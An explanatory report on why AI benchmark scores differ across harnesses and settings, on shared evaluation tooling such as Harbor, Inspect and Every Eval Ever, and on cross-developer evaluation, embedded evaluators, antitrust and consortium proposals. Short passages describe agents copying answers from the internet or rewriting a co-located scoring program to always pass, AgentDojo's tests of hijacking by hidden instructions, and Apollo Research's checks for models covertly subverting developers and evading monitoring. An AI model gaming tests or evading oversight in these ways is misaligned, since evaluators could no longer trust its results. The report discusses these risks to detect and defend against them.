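GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme example. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical human player. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

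Astra got 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It got 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using earlier work. The two scores come from different effort settings, so the harness isn't the only difference between them. ARC Prize also published the scores at each setting, in per cent:

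| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. The harness also determines whether the benchmark is saturated. All six scores are within about three points of each other in the Provider Adapter harness, but they range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness.

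OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text.

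Harness effects on other benchmarks are usually smaller, but they can still determine which model appears to be ahead. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic measured 57.5% for GPT-5.2-Codex in the Terminus 2 harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in Terminus 2, which put it 7.9 points ahead when both models used that harness but only 0.7 points ahead when GPT-5.2-Codex used OpenAI's.

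The effort setting mattered about as much. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort and 61.1% at medium. The effort setting may be why LayerLens reported only 58.8% for the same model in Terminus 2, although a different version of the benchmark could also explain it.

### Why the model can still matter more

A much broader experiment found that the choice of model usually matters far more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in both Terminus 2 and its developer's own harness, with three attempts at each task.

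The team used a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a baseline reflecting the benchmark's difficulty, an effect of the AI model, an effect of the harness and an unexplained remainder. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst AI models were 0.451 apart, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

This is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results, because the 0.087 is an average over 54 benchmarks, many of which probably depend less on remembering earlier steps than a long game with unknown rules does. Shi and colleagues also compared harnesses that were more alike. All four were built to help models get work done, whereas ARC Prize deliberately kept its Standard harness minimal.

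The models also ranged widely, from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were among the leading models at the time. Developers usually compare their newest model with its closest rivals, and the scores are often only a few points apart. An average harness effect of almost nine points could easily reverse such a ranking.

Results from Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from the larger collection, show this on a small scale. The scores are in per cent:

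| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4 | 11.0 |

GPT-5.5 leads in both columns, but comparing its Terminus 2 score (19.5%) with Claude's score from Anthropic's harness (20.7%) would put Claude ahead. That gap is a single task, and each model attempted each task only once per harness, so it could also be due to chance.

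An average can also hide differences between models. GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 did slightly worse in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, than in Terminus 2. The gaps, of only one or two tasks, are weak evidence that a harness designed for one company's models may not suit another's.

### The developer's harness or a common one?

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test its models with the settings it uses in its own products. It trains the models to rely on their earlier reasoning and to continue from summaries when a conversation gets long. A harness that removes these features tests the model under conditions few customers encounter.

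This argument is strongest when the goal is to find the most a model can do, as in tests for dangerous skills. Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability with an experimental harness as with the company's standard one. An evaluator who used only the standard harness would have seriously underestimated the model.

ARC Prize wanted a simple harness because it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. If every developer uses its own harness, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in which harness is used, since it recommends comparing models through evaluations that use the settings from ChatGPT and Codex. But a common harness can still favor some models. If it discards private reasoning, it will put models that depend on that reasoning at the greatest disadvantage.

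Evaluators can report results from both harnesses, as ARC Prize now does, with clear labels. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The main drawback is cost. Testing Astra at maximum effort cost $26,098 in the Standard harness and another $17,332 in the Provider Adapter harness, which many academic groups couldn't afford.

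Reporting both scores also leaves open which one to compare with human performance. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. The human players had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize advises readers to treat the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

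Developers still mix settings in their announcements. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5.5 at extra-high effort with GPT-6 Astra at high effort, using OpenAI's figure for Astra. It chose the setting at which each model scored highest. This is a reasonable way to compare the models at their best, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high, and the standard error for Opus 5.5 was 2.6 points.

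When Opus 5.5 was tested, safeguards handed some tasks to older models, as happened with Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic says this probably lowered Opus 5.5's scores on benchmarks for cybersecurity, biology and AI development.

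## How can one evaluation be run by many parties?

Several organisations can run the same evaluation if its tasks, computing environment and scoring rules come in a format that all their software can use. Without a common format, engineers have to connect each benchmark separately to each agent program (a harness such as Claude Code or Codex). For 80 benchmarks and 22 agent programs, that would take 80 × 22 = 1,760 connections. With a common format, each benchmark and each program connects only once, so 80 + 22 = 102 connections are enough.

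Harbor, the project behind the 54-benchmark experiment on models and harnesses, had reached roughly those numbers by May 2026. Shi and colleagues count more than 200 new agentic benchmarks since 2024. Each new benchmark would need one connection under the new approach, instead of 22 under the old one.

### Harbor's task format

Harbor began as software for Terminal-Bench. Each Harbor task has four parts. The instruction describes what the agent program must do. The environment is the isolated computer system the agent works in, with the files and software it needs. The tests determine whether the agent succeeded, and the solution is a worked answer that shows the task is possible. For HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of 164 buggy Python programs, the instruction is to repair a program, the environment contains that program, the tests run the repaired version, and the solution is a correct repair.

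An adapter is a program that converts an existing benchmark into this format. Its author rewrites the tasks, rebuilds the environment and attaches the scoring rules, then checks that the benchmark's own solutions all pass the tests. All 164 passed for HumanEvalFix, but only 97% passed for SWE-Bench Pro, where fifteen official solutions were invalid and nine tasks timed out. Before Harbor accepts an adapter, an automated reviewer, one to three trained people and the team's lead all check it.

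Converting a benchmark sometimes requires repairing it. For DA-Code, a benchmark of data-science tasks, Harbor's contributors made 11 corrections to the scoring script and left out one category of tasks, reducing the total from 500 to 479. Everyone who runs DA-Code through Harbor benefits from the corrections, but their scores may not be comparable with those from the original version.

### Checking a copy against the original

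Shi and colleagues run a "parity experiment" to test whether an adapter has changed a benchmark's difficulty. They run the original and the Harbor version with the same model, agent program, tools and settings, normally three times each. The adapter passes if the gap between the two average scores is consistent with their standard errors, each calculated as s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and k is the number of runs.

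Three runs of all 479 DA-Code tasks showed no statistically significant difference between the two versions. The two versions of SciCode, a set of 80 scientific programming problems, also agreed within the expected error. The team compared the versions of FeatureBench on 30 of its 200 tasks and attributes the disagreements that remained to random variation.

Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty, so an adapter can pass even if it makes the benchmark several points harder. Suppose the original scores 60, 62 and 64, and the Harbor version scores 57, 59 and 61. The averages are 62 and 59, each with a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. The adapter would pass, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points. Adapters for noisy benchmarks also pass more easily, because the standard errors are larger.

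Some comparisons cover only a small part of a benchmark. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks on finding software vulnerabilities, but the comparison used ten because the files needed to check every solution take up about 10 terabytes. Other comparisons use an intermediate version. For QuixBugs, one experiment compared the original with an earlier Terminal-Bench version, and another compared that version with Harbor's. Two small differences, each within the expected error, could add up to a larger one.

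In many of the original benchmarks, the model answers directly, without an agent program. For these, the team added the same agent program to both versions before comparing them. This isolates the effect of the adapter, but it doesn't show that a Harbor score is comparable with the published scores. For example, on Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles, agents that write code to find the answer score substantially higher than models that answer directly.

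### Inspect and its library of evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develop Inspect, another widely used system. Harbor standardises the task, while Inspect provides components for building evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* lists components for writing prompts, giving models tools, holding conversations over several turns and using a model to grade answers. Other developers can add components as separate packages. The Institute also includes Harbor tasks in Inspect's catalogue.

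Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Many are from Inspect Evals, a library that the UK AI Security Institute set up with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. The UK institute says that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and meant that few outsiders reviewed the code.

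*inspect evals*, the project's page on the funding website Manifund, lists METR, the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, among the library's users. Some use it to check that their systems are set up correctly before testing a new model, or to investigate a surprising result. An organisation can therefore benefit from shared benchmarks even if its most important tests are private.

Maintaining such a library was hard. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe the first eight months of Inspect Evals, when it had just over 70 evaluations. They organised volunteers into five-week groups of five to ten engineers under a project manager. Each volunteer had to write a plan for review before coding, and pairs of volunteers checked each other's work.

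The maintainers also ran leading models on part of each benchmark and investigated any score that differed from the original result by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, because benchmark papers often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Whenever someone updated an evaluation, the maintainers had to repeat the manual tests.

Cost made these checks less reliable. Contributors who couldn't afford a full run used a random sample limited to $100 or 10–20% of the questions. If a model averages 50% on a benchmark, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of about five points. Even with a perfect copy of the benchmark, the score would then fall outside a five-point margin about a third of the time. A sample can also leave out rare questions that the new version handles wrongly.

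Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations in May 2026 because, according to its *About the Register*, it could no longer maintain quality and compatibility in a single package. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals links each listing to a fixed version of the code, so everyone who follows the instructions runs the same version. Under this arrangement, people who know an evaluation well maintain it, but quality may vary more between listings. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, restricts changes to the library's own code to pre-approved contributors.

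### Same name, different software

Two older frameworks, lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI and HELM from Stanford University, do for text questions much of what Harbor does for agents. HELM also reports several measures for each test, while many leaderboards report only accuracy. Each framework makes a benchmark easy to rerun, but two frameworks can implement the same benchmark differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because of differences in the evaluation software.

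Two programs can report different scores for a model even when they measure the same prediction error. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. One common script measures length in tokens, the pieces into which a model divides words, while lm-evaluation-harness can measure it in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 by the token count and 8.79 by the word count. Someone who saw only the label "perplexity" could easily conclude that one version of the model was much worse.

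Using a single framework doesn't guarantee identical results either. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with HELM's official records. On one benchmark, the rerun used different examples than the official run because the order of rows in the data had changed. On another, the official records contained empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored as zero. The rerun produced real answers and slightly higher scores. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, which the team considers consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers.

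### Sharing results

A common format makes a benchmark easier to run, but running it still costs money. The 54-benchmark experiment cost more than $300,000 in computing. Organisations can avoid some of that expense by reusing each other's results, provided they know how each result was produced.

Published code often isn't enough for another party to reconstruct a published result. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) tried to reconstruct published results for 124 evaluations in one version of Inspect Evals and found enough evidence for only 14. For most of the other 110, the saved evidence couldn't be tied to the published result, or the scores needed for a comparison were missing. These evaluations may still work, but a new run couldn't show how the old result was produced.

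The same saved answers can also produce different rankings under different scoring rules, so a useful record needs to include the rule as well as the answers. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, so a lower score is better. Under the published scoring method, Gemini 2.0 scored 20.8% and GPT-4o-mini scored 27.2%. A disputed alternative that counts the same attacks differently reverses their order, with GPT-4o-mini at 19.7% and Gemini 2.0 at 32.0%. Claude 3.5 ranked first under both methods.

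Every Eval Ever, a project by Batzner and colleagues, provides a standard format for such records. Each record describes one evaluation run and gives details of who ran it, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to read the score, including whether lower is better. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. Converters translate the output of HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this format. In May 2026, the shared database had more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

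The database keeps results that conflict, so both LLaMA scores can appear with their sources. But putting results in a standard form can't recover information that the evaluator never published. About 98% of the results don't identify the service or software that ran the model. The project accepts incomplete records because stricter rules would exclude most existing results. Its automatic checks cover the form of a record but not whether the score is correct.

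### Counting each result once

Every Eval Ever gives every run its own identifier and leaves removing duplicates to whoever analyses the data. The Evaluation Cards project does some of this work. Its software first assigns one identifier to different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so that two copies of one result don't look like results for two models. The project's own check of benchmark names showed that this matching is far from perfect.

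Reuel and colleagues then place each score in a hierarchy with five levels. The table traces the GPT-5 "MATH" score of 0.994 through it.

| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
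| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The hierarchy helps analysts avoid counting a composite and its components as separate evidence. For example, it places MMLU-Pro under Open LLM Leaderboard v2, whose average already includes the MMLU-Pro score. It also places a score for algebra alone under the mathematics benchmark it belongs to, so that readers don't mistake it for the overall score.

This only works if someone has recorded how the benchmarks are related. The hierarchy also can't show whether two benchmarks with different questions rank models in the same order. Shi and colleagues studied that separately, using Harbor's results.

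### Shared faults and leaked answers

When many organisations use one version of a test, they also share its mistakes. GAIA2 tests agents in simulated apps where events, such as a message arriving, happen while the agent works. Human reviewers examined four of its tasks in Harbor and found that the adapter never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for. Every attempt timed out, whatever the agent did. If ten companies had run those tasks, all would have reported failures, and their agreement would have made the tasks look very hard.

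Harbor's earlier checks hadn't caught the fault. All 800 official GAIA2 solutions had passed, and the team had compared 100 tasks with the original. These checks may have missed the fault because the adapter has two modes. The comparison used GAIA2's own agent, while the large experiment used general-purpose agent programs, which connect to the simulated apps in a different way. Reviewers found the problem only after filtering for tasks that leading models usually failed, which would not have revealed a fault that made tasks too easy.

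Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library can spread errors in this way and could also lead evaluators to neglect abilities it doesn't cover. Separate implementations provide some protection, because differences between their results can reveal a fault, but they also bring back much of the duplicated work the library was meant to prevent.

Open sharing also makes it easier for test items to end up in training data. Shi and colleagues published records of 793,698 attempts at Harbor's tasks. Outsiders can use these records to check the scoring, but a developer who trained a model on them would be giving it practice on the test.

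Agents can also find answers during the test. If a task's instruction contains a recognisable identifier, an agent with internet access can look up the public dataset and copy the answer. An agent that shares a computer environment with the scoring program may be able to alter that program to always award a pass. Running the official solutions usually won't reveal either weakness. Harbor's reviewers now look for these weaknesses and require contributors to fix them by restricting internet access, hiding identifiers or separating the scoring program from the agent.

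Keeping a test's questions private reduces the risk of leaks but makes the test harder to share. Owners of private test sets each restrict access in their own way, and Abbas and colleagues found it difficult to obtain results on these sets for Inspect Evals. They recommend a single trusted procedure for storing private tests and running models on them.

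## Who coordinates evaluation across developers, and what prevents more of it?

No single organisation coordinates AI evaluation across developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, a few independent evaluators work with several companies, and government institutes share methods and some results. Most of this work is voluntary, and developers usually decide who may test their unreleased models and on what terms. Leaks, commercial incentives, limited access to models and uncertainty about US antitrust law make closer coordination harder.

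### Companies that test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other company's models. A developer normally runs these tests only on its own models, and it can overlook problems that its tests weren't designed to find. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that cross-testing helps avoid such blind spots. It can also provide evidence about overlap, since running both companies' private tests on the same models shows whether the two sets tend to flag the same ones.

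The exercise covered only publicly released models, which Felstead considers a potential shortcoming. Any fault the testers found was in a product that customers could already use.

The two companies later discussed a successor. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, the agreement would be legally binding. Each company would test the other's commercial models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, and neither would keep the other's data.

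News reports differ on what happened to the talks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote on 22 September that they were continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. The original headline, that they "neared" a deal, fits Ehsan's version slightly better, but he writes for an investing site and his account alone is weak evidence. None of these reports describes a signed agreement.

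Companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information. It has published very little about how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell whether members exchange tests or results.

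### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator that works with several developers can apply the same methods to each. SecureBio comes close to this in biology, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used versions of its virology test. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but on different terms.

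On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
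- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.
- METR is in the third tier, which combines similar publication rights with access close to an employee's.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models could covertly work against their developers, is sending a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

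The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | In the first stage, selected models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
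| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones, and METR can question them publicly | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Neither company can suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo faces an extra restriction on what it learns from conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

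Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's own description supports him. The company says evaluators get some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, which is less than an employee's access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access could still expand.

These arrangements allow closer scrutiny of each company, but they don't provide a common evaluation. Apollo will investigate different questions at OpenAI than METR will at Anthropic, so readers won't be able to use their findings to rank the two companies. METR has agreements with both, so it is in the best position to compare them if they give it similar access.

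### What governments share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates it in 2026.

Institutes can avoid some repeated work by exchanging results for the same model. The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its US counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024, the US institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

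The wider network has mostly produced shared principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists those that members support. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they design it, choose settings that suit that purpose, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, include estimates of uncertainty and report each evaluation separately. If developers followed these principles, readers would at least know when two scores came from different setups.

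Members haven't settled how much to disclose about tests for dangerous abilities, how flexible reporting templates should be, or how best to evaluate whole AI systems rather than models. Their list also has no principle for when a developer or institute may rely on another's results instead of running its own test, so a cautious organisation has good reason to repeat tests.

Felstead notes that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act sets evaluation, risk reduction and reporting requirements for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. He argues that such rules raise safety standards in a coordinated way because they apply to all these companies at once. But companies that are all required to test their models can still use different tests.

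### Leaks and private tests

Sharing a test more widely makes contamination more likely and can give attackers questions about weapons or hacking. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that evaluators use special methods to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and that criminals could do the same if those methods leaked.

She suggests that the British and American institutes ask two questions before they share something with the network. Does it contain a company's sensitive information? Could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? If both answers are no, they should share it. If either is yes, they should withhold it for now, or perhaps share it with one trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

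| Information | Thurnherr's category |
|---|---|
| Evaluation standards and software | Share by default |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Decide case by case |
| Test results, shared after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| Test results, shared before a model's release | Withhold by default |
| Access to an unreleased model | Withhold by default |

This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it rules out some of the most useful sharing, because pre-release results could spare a second institute from repeating a test while there is still time to fix the model. Thurnherr worries that companies would stop cooperating with an institute if its results might reach their competitors. The US and UK had already partly solved this problem for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by sharing results with each other under a separate agreement.

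Alternatively, a trusted steward could hold a private test, run it on every company's models and publish only the scores. Developers would not receive the questions as a file or have to show their models to competitors. The steward would still need some protection, because questions sent to a model on a developer's servers pass through that developer's systems. A promise not to retain data, like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, would reduce this risk but might be hard to verify.

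Confidentiality is a problem when evaluators need to see a company's secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of an evaluation team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

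A company that can choose its evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could lower standards across the market. If every model needed a certificate and every certificate had the same value, the least demanding evaluators would attract the most customers. Stricter evaluators would then have to relax their standards or lose business.

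OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own embedded evaluators. Anthropic's first was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, though they would still depend on Anthropic for access.

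Control over publication matters as much as money. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Some trade secrets can also be relevant to a model's risks, so evaluators and companies disagree about what to redact. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on, and METR's final terms are consistent with that.

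Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that the industry adopt standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable deal. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

They also propose that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. This could give companies a commercial reason to accept outside scrutiny, since a company that refused would lose the contract. But it would work only if governments rejected weak audits. Otherwise, companies could hire the most lenient auditor.

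### Access to models

Most outside assessments use only public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers give deeper access, they usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and rarely publish the terms. Readers may therefore struggle to tell whether two evaluators who reached the same conclusion saw equally good evidence.

The paper proposes four "assurance levels". Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2 involves more private information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader assessment of its risks. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for developers of advanced AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet achievable.

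Such labels could help with coordination even if evaluators use different tests. A government that received two Level 2 reports would know that both involved fairly deep access. It would learn much less from the labels about the quality of the tests.

Researchers who test public products without a contract may also need legal protection. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for "safe harbors", which protect people who test AI systems in good faith. According to Princeton CITP's account, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that software security has rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. For AI flaws, he said, his own procedure was to write a paper and post it online. A flaw in one model can also affect every company whose products use that model, so it isn't clear who should hear about it first.

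### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety testing under this rule.

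The legal risk is greater if companies agree on what to do about a result. Suppose two developers promise each other to stop training similar models whenever either one's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The test itself is unlikely to break the law, but a court might treat the promise as an illegal restriction on output because it limits what both companies produce. There is no agreement to prosecute if each company decides on its own to stop, and companies don't violate antitrust law by obeying a law that requires them to stop.

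Access to a competitor's unreleased model could reveal the competitor's plans or the model's likely release date, and sharing such information can make it easier for companies to avoid competing. Companies therefore have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to limit cross-testing to released models.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already provides some legal protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to certain joint research projects, and participants who notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on test methods, but not an agreement to pause development.

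Companies can also describe a planned project to the Department of Justice and ask how it would respond. In December 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included a "safety zone" for groups with a combined market share of no more than 20%, but this would probably have been little help to the leading AI companies. Even favourable guidance wouldn't stop private parties from suing.

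Congress could remove more of the uncertainty by exempting the sharing of safety information, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year.

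The companies have taken different positions on how much antitrust law restricts them. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic had also completed their 2025 exercise without a new exemption. Antitrust law therefore probably isn't the main obstacle to joint tests of released models, though it may still discourage binding agreements about what happens when a model fails.

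### An international consortium

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers, evaluators and governments form an international consortium. It would set standards, advise regulators and decide which evaluators were qualified to test for which risks.

A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large system. The consortium would decide whether the system was among the most advanced, based mainly on the computing power involved. If it was, the consortium could assign several accredited evaluators according to their strengths, and each would recommend approving or rejecting the system. Systems similar to earlier ones would face equally strict tests but wouldn't need the same continuous search for unexpected abilities.

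The consortium would stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators and could distribute work more sensibly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of half of all evaluation organisations studying deception while none studies long-term planning. The consortium could move some of them to long-term planning and still arrange independent checks of important results.

However, some of the mechanisms look hard to implement. The paper suggests hiding evaluators' identities from developers, so that an evaluator could reject a model without fear of losing future work. It concedes that this may be unrealistic in a small field where people know each other. Anonymity is also incompatible with embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's office.

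The consortium would also set the price of evaluations to keep evaluators from all choosing the same profitable risks. Price-fixing between competitors is among the clearest violations of US antitrust law, even when it is well-intentioned. The paper acknowledges that setting prices may require an exception or a government mandate. The proposal could therefore create a bigger antitrust problem than the joint tests companies already run.

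Enforcement would be harder still. The paper compares the consortium with Quality Assurance International, which certifies organic food. A country can keep uncertified food out of its shops on its own, but a dangerous AI system trained elsewhere could still affect it. The consortium would therefore need very broad participation, and developers might join only to steer it towards their own interests or to learn from others without contributing.

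Narrower parts of the plan seem more achievable. The AAIMES Network already works on shared methods, and Brundage and colleagues called in January 2026 for an accreditation programme for auditors. Neither would give one body the power to assign evaluators or set their prices.

### Independent test runners

A 2026 proposal with a simpler goal would have independent organisations produce the benchmark scores that developers announce. It follows the example of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Participation is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings help to sell cars. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

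Under the proposal, a developer would give an independent runner access to a nearly final model at least a week before release and choose which benchmarks to run. The runner would commit in advance to publishing the results at launch. It could report scores from both a standard setup and the developer's own. Developers could also give the runner their private tests, so that it could run them on competitors' models without publishing the questions.

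The organisations running the evaluations would be non-profits funded by companies, governments and donors. None would depend on a single funder, and AI companies would have no seats on their boards. Separate organisations could cover coding, biosecurity and other specialities.

This plan would largely fix inconsistent setups and turn some private tests into shared ones. It would do less about selective reporting, because developers would still choose the benchmarks. A runner could limit selective reporting by requiring a small core set of benchmarks for every model and letting developers add others.

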